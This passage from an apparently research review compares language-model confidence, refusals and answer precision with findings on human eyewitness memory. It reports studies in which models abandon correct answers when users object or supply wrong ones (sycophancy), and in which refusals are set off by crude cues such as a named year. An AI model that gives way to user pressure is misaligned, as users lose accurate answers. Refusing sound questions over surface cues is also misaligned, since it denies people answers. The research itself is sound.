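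The same process can go wrong without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse. Recognizing the name was apparently enough to stop Haiku from refusing, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his.

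This is close to the human error, and the mechanisms are similar, at least in outline. In both, a signal of recognition, separate from the answer itself, makes a response more likely. The evidence is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

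Refusals can also depend on cruder cues. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, some of them about events after its training data ended. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about these later events. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. Nearly every question about later events named a year, so a recent date may have triggered the refusals.

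Kazei therefore checked whether a model's activations predicted a refusal better than the wording of the question did, and found that they did by 7 percentage points in Qwen and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. But pushing Qwen's activations towards refusal mostly changed its opening words. Only about a third of the replies that began like a refusal ended as one, and the result was the same when Kazei instead supplied the opening words. Researchers who judge replies only by their opening words could easily overestimate their control over what a model reports.

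Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity by using invented facts. They taught a model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it on ordinary trivia to report what it knew. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This rules out familiarity from the original training data, but perhaps not familiarity from learning the fictional answers. The model got 51% of the questions right, which suggests that the test mixed questions it had studied with questions it hadn't. If so, it could have done well by recognizing the ones it had studied.

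### Answers that are too precise

People often give answers that are more precise than their knowledge supports, partly because a vague answer seems unhelpful. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tested four models on when and where famous people were born and died. Their scoring resembles Yaniv and Foster's, because it measures how informative an answer is by the logarithm of its width. A correct date earns

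100 × log(1,000 / width in years) / log(365,000),

which gives 100 points for the exact day, 54 for the year and 36 for the decade. A wrong answer loses 100 points, and an abstention scores zero. If a model has a 60% chance of getting the day right and a 95% chance of getting the year right, it can expect 20 points for giving the day and 46 for giving the year.

The table shows the results for dates. The first number in each cell is quantity, which counts a correct answer at any level of detail, and the second is the average score.

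| | Usual answers | Told to be less precise when unsure | Cut to a fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14%, −74 | 14%, −74 | 87%, 3 | 56%, 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38%, −24 | 39%, −20 | 75%, 15 | 70%, 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 20 | 62%, 22 | 84%, 29 | 70%, 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50%, −3 | 57%, 7 | 83%, 30 | 63%, 16 |

For the third column, the researchers removed detail from the usual answers, keeping only the century for LFM and the year for the others. Ministral's quantity nearly doubled, so it had often given the right year with a wrong day or month. Some of that gain is an artifact of the scoring, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it was more precise than their reference, even though the extra detail might have been true.

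Asking the models to be less precise when they were unsure helped little with dates, though it helped Gemma with places. Training worked better for the three smaller models. To build the training examples, the researchers generated 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise version that at least 16 of them supported. If the answers differed on the day but agreed on 1879, the training example gave "1879" as the answer. If no version had enough support, it gave "I don't know".

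The trained models also gave less precise answers to other kinds of question, and did so more often when their confidence had been low before training. The size of this effect varied widely. Low confidence multiplied the odds of a coarser answer from Qwen by about 11 on one set of questions, but raised the odds for LFM by only about a third on another. Gemma often did worse after training because it replaced abstentions with wrong answers.

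This training has the same weakness as confidence based on agreement. If a model gives the same wrong year 16 times out of 20, it learns to state that year. The method also has no equivalent of the informativeness criterion that stops people from giving very vague answers. When the researchers ranked right answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, empty replies such as "an author" won more comparisons than they lost against every model's real answers.

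So far the similarity is only in behavior. People in the experiments on grain size gave coarser answers when errors carried larger penalties and when their memories had faded. Most of these models hardly changed their answers when asked to. They may give full dates because biographies contain them, or because benchmarks reward exact answers. Nobody has shown that a model is too precise because it weighs how vague an answer will sound, which is Ackerman and Goldsmith's explanation for people.

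### Pressure and approval

When an officer approves of a witness's choice, the witness becomes more confident in it, even if it is wrong. Most studies of models have instead measured whether the answer changes after disapproval.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model and stated how often this adviser was right. The first model could keep or change its answer.

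Bayes' rule says how much the advice should matter. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(.8 × .3) / (.8 × .3 + .2 × .7) = .63,

so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to .90. The models gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, compared with what the rule requires.

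The models also stuck to an answer more when they could see that it was theirs. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Witnesses at repeated lineups also tend to stick to their first choice. But experimenters can't remove a witness's memory of choosing, whereas they could remove Gemma's earlier choice completely because it was recorded only in the text the model was given.

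Challenging an answer can help as well as harm. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had models answer exam-style multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply briefly (96 tokens, a few sentences) or at length (1,024 tokens) before giving a final answer.

| | Right at first (%) | Right answers dropped (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in quantity (points) |
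|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, brief | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, brief | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |

If a model drops a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones when challenged, the challenge raises accuracy as long as the model's initial accuracy was below c/(c + k). Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66%, below its limit of .432/.568, or 76%.

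This gain may come more from room to reason than from the challenge, because the models had to give their first answer without reasoning but could reason before their second. A neutral request to think again might have worked as well, but Lee didn't test one. But the challenge did some harm that doubt alone can't explain. With long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11% of the right answers to which it had given at least 90% confidence.

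Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the effects of a user's attitude separately from those of the information the user supplies. After a model gave a short answer, the user asked again, agreed, objected, or supplied a right or wrong answer. Supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. A plausible wrong answer often made models abandon a right one. Objecting without offering an alternative unsettled right answers but corrected few wrong ones.

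Tran collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after a second request. Asking several more times corrected two of these errors, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When allowed to abstain, the model withheld 94% of these errors, but also 62% of the answers it had got right twice. The requests asked for brief answers, so these results don't conflict with the idea that the models in the other experiment improved by reasoning.

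Tran's measures of confidence gave different results. As the conversation went on, Qwen2.5-7B stated less confidence, even when it was getting more answers right, but the probabilities of the words in its answers often rose. When the model judged whether its own answer was true, agreement from the user made almost no difference. These results therefore show no clear counterpart to the witness who becomes more confident after hearing "Good, you identified the suspect".

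However, tone can have its own effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in a prompt raised models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. In the witness experiments, feedback also raised confidence and weakened resolution, but that feedback was about a particular choice.

Researchers still dispute why models give way when challenged. Many blame training on people's preferences, which rewards a model for pleasing its users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues in which giving way increased mainly during this training. But it also cites evidence that small base models, which haven't had this training, abandon about half of their answers after a challenge that gives no reason. If base models also give way,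 some of the behavior may come from imitating conversations in which the person who objects is usually right.

Lee also tried to stop Qwen3-4B from giving way by changing its activations. When the model answered without reasoning first, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 14% to 1.5%. The change made the model less likely to switch answers whether they were right or wrong, so it may have affected a general readiness to switch rather than anything specifically social. Psychologists explain the effect on witnesses differently, saying that people use an officer's approval to infer how sure they must have been. So far, the model resembles witnesses only in some of its behavior.

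A remedy for a human reporting error may also work in language models, even if the error has a different cause there. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model records its claims and its confidence in them before it reads the user's reply. Police do the same when they record a witness's confidence before anyone comments on her choice from a lineup.

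### Where the comparison breaks down

A witness reports on an event she saw, but a model answering from its training has no such event to recall. It has learned from many texts, some of which contradict each other, so it is more like a student taking a general-knowledge test. Park and colleagues point out that people can also judge a fact by remembering where they learned it. Someone who recalls reading it in a tabloid has a reason for doubt that a model usually lacks.

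Koriat and Goldsmith's model also assumes that a person has one best candidate answer. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so when it abstains, there may be no single answer it withheld, and we can often say only which answers it tends to give. Researchers can measure how consistent a model is by asking it the same question 20 times in separate conversations, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts.

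The report criterion also has a different origin. People set theirs according to the consequences they would face for an error, including embarrassment. A model's criterion comes partly from its training and partly from the prompt, and Moon found that adding one line to the prompt can shift it enormously. Describing a model as cautious or bold based on one prompt is therefore risky.

Reasoning and search create a bigger problem for the comparison. Koriat and Goldsmith's students became more accurate by screening their answers. A model that reasons for longer may find an answer it didn't have at first, and a model that searches the web can look one up. Its quantity and accuracy scores may then both rise, but researchers couldn't use the gain to judge its monitoring. To compare models with students, researchers need to keep reasoning and search the same in forced and free report.

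### An experiment on mechanism

Familiarity is the most promising error to test, because researchers can already change the familiarity signal in a model. The test would use invented people, such as 400 names assigned at random to four groups. The model would read texts that mention two groups often and the other two rarely. The texts would give hometowns for one common group and one rare group, repeating them equally often for both. This would separate knowing an answer from having seen the question, which went together in the fictional questions used by Park and colleagues. Human volunteers could study a shorter list with the same design.

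The human participants and the models would then have to name a hometown for each person, and afterwards could choose which answers to report. The forced answers would show whether frequent mentions had improved knowledge. If they hadn't, but both participants and models reported more hometowns for familiar people whose hometown they had never read, they would share the error, though this would show only a similarity in behavior.

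Researchers could test whether familiarity causes the error by suppressing the model's features for known names, which would weaken the recognition signal. If familiarity is the cause, the model should then withhold its guesses about familiar people but give the same forced answers as before. It should also still report the hometowns it had learned, because if it refused every question, the result would not explain the error. Experimenters can't suppress this signal in people, but they could tell volunteers that some names had appeared often for no reason. If people use familiarity as a cue, the warning should reduce their guesses about those names more than their correct reports.

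A similar design could test how agreement affects confidence. Researchers could write ten texts about each invented person, seven giving one hometown and three another, and toss a coin to decide which town counts as correct. Different volunteers, and different copies of a model, would each read five of the ten. Koriat's account predicts that those whose texts mostly gave the rarer town would be less sure of their answer, on average, than those whose texts mostly gave the common one, and that the coin toss would make no difference. Models might show this pattern too, but a program that merely counted texts would also show it. To show that agreement itself drives a model's confidence, researchers would have to find where the model represents agreement, change that signal without changing the chosen town, and see whether the model then reported fewer answers.
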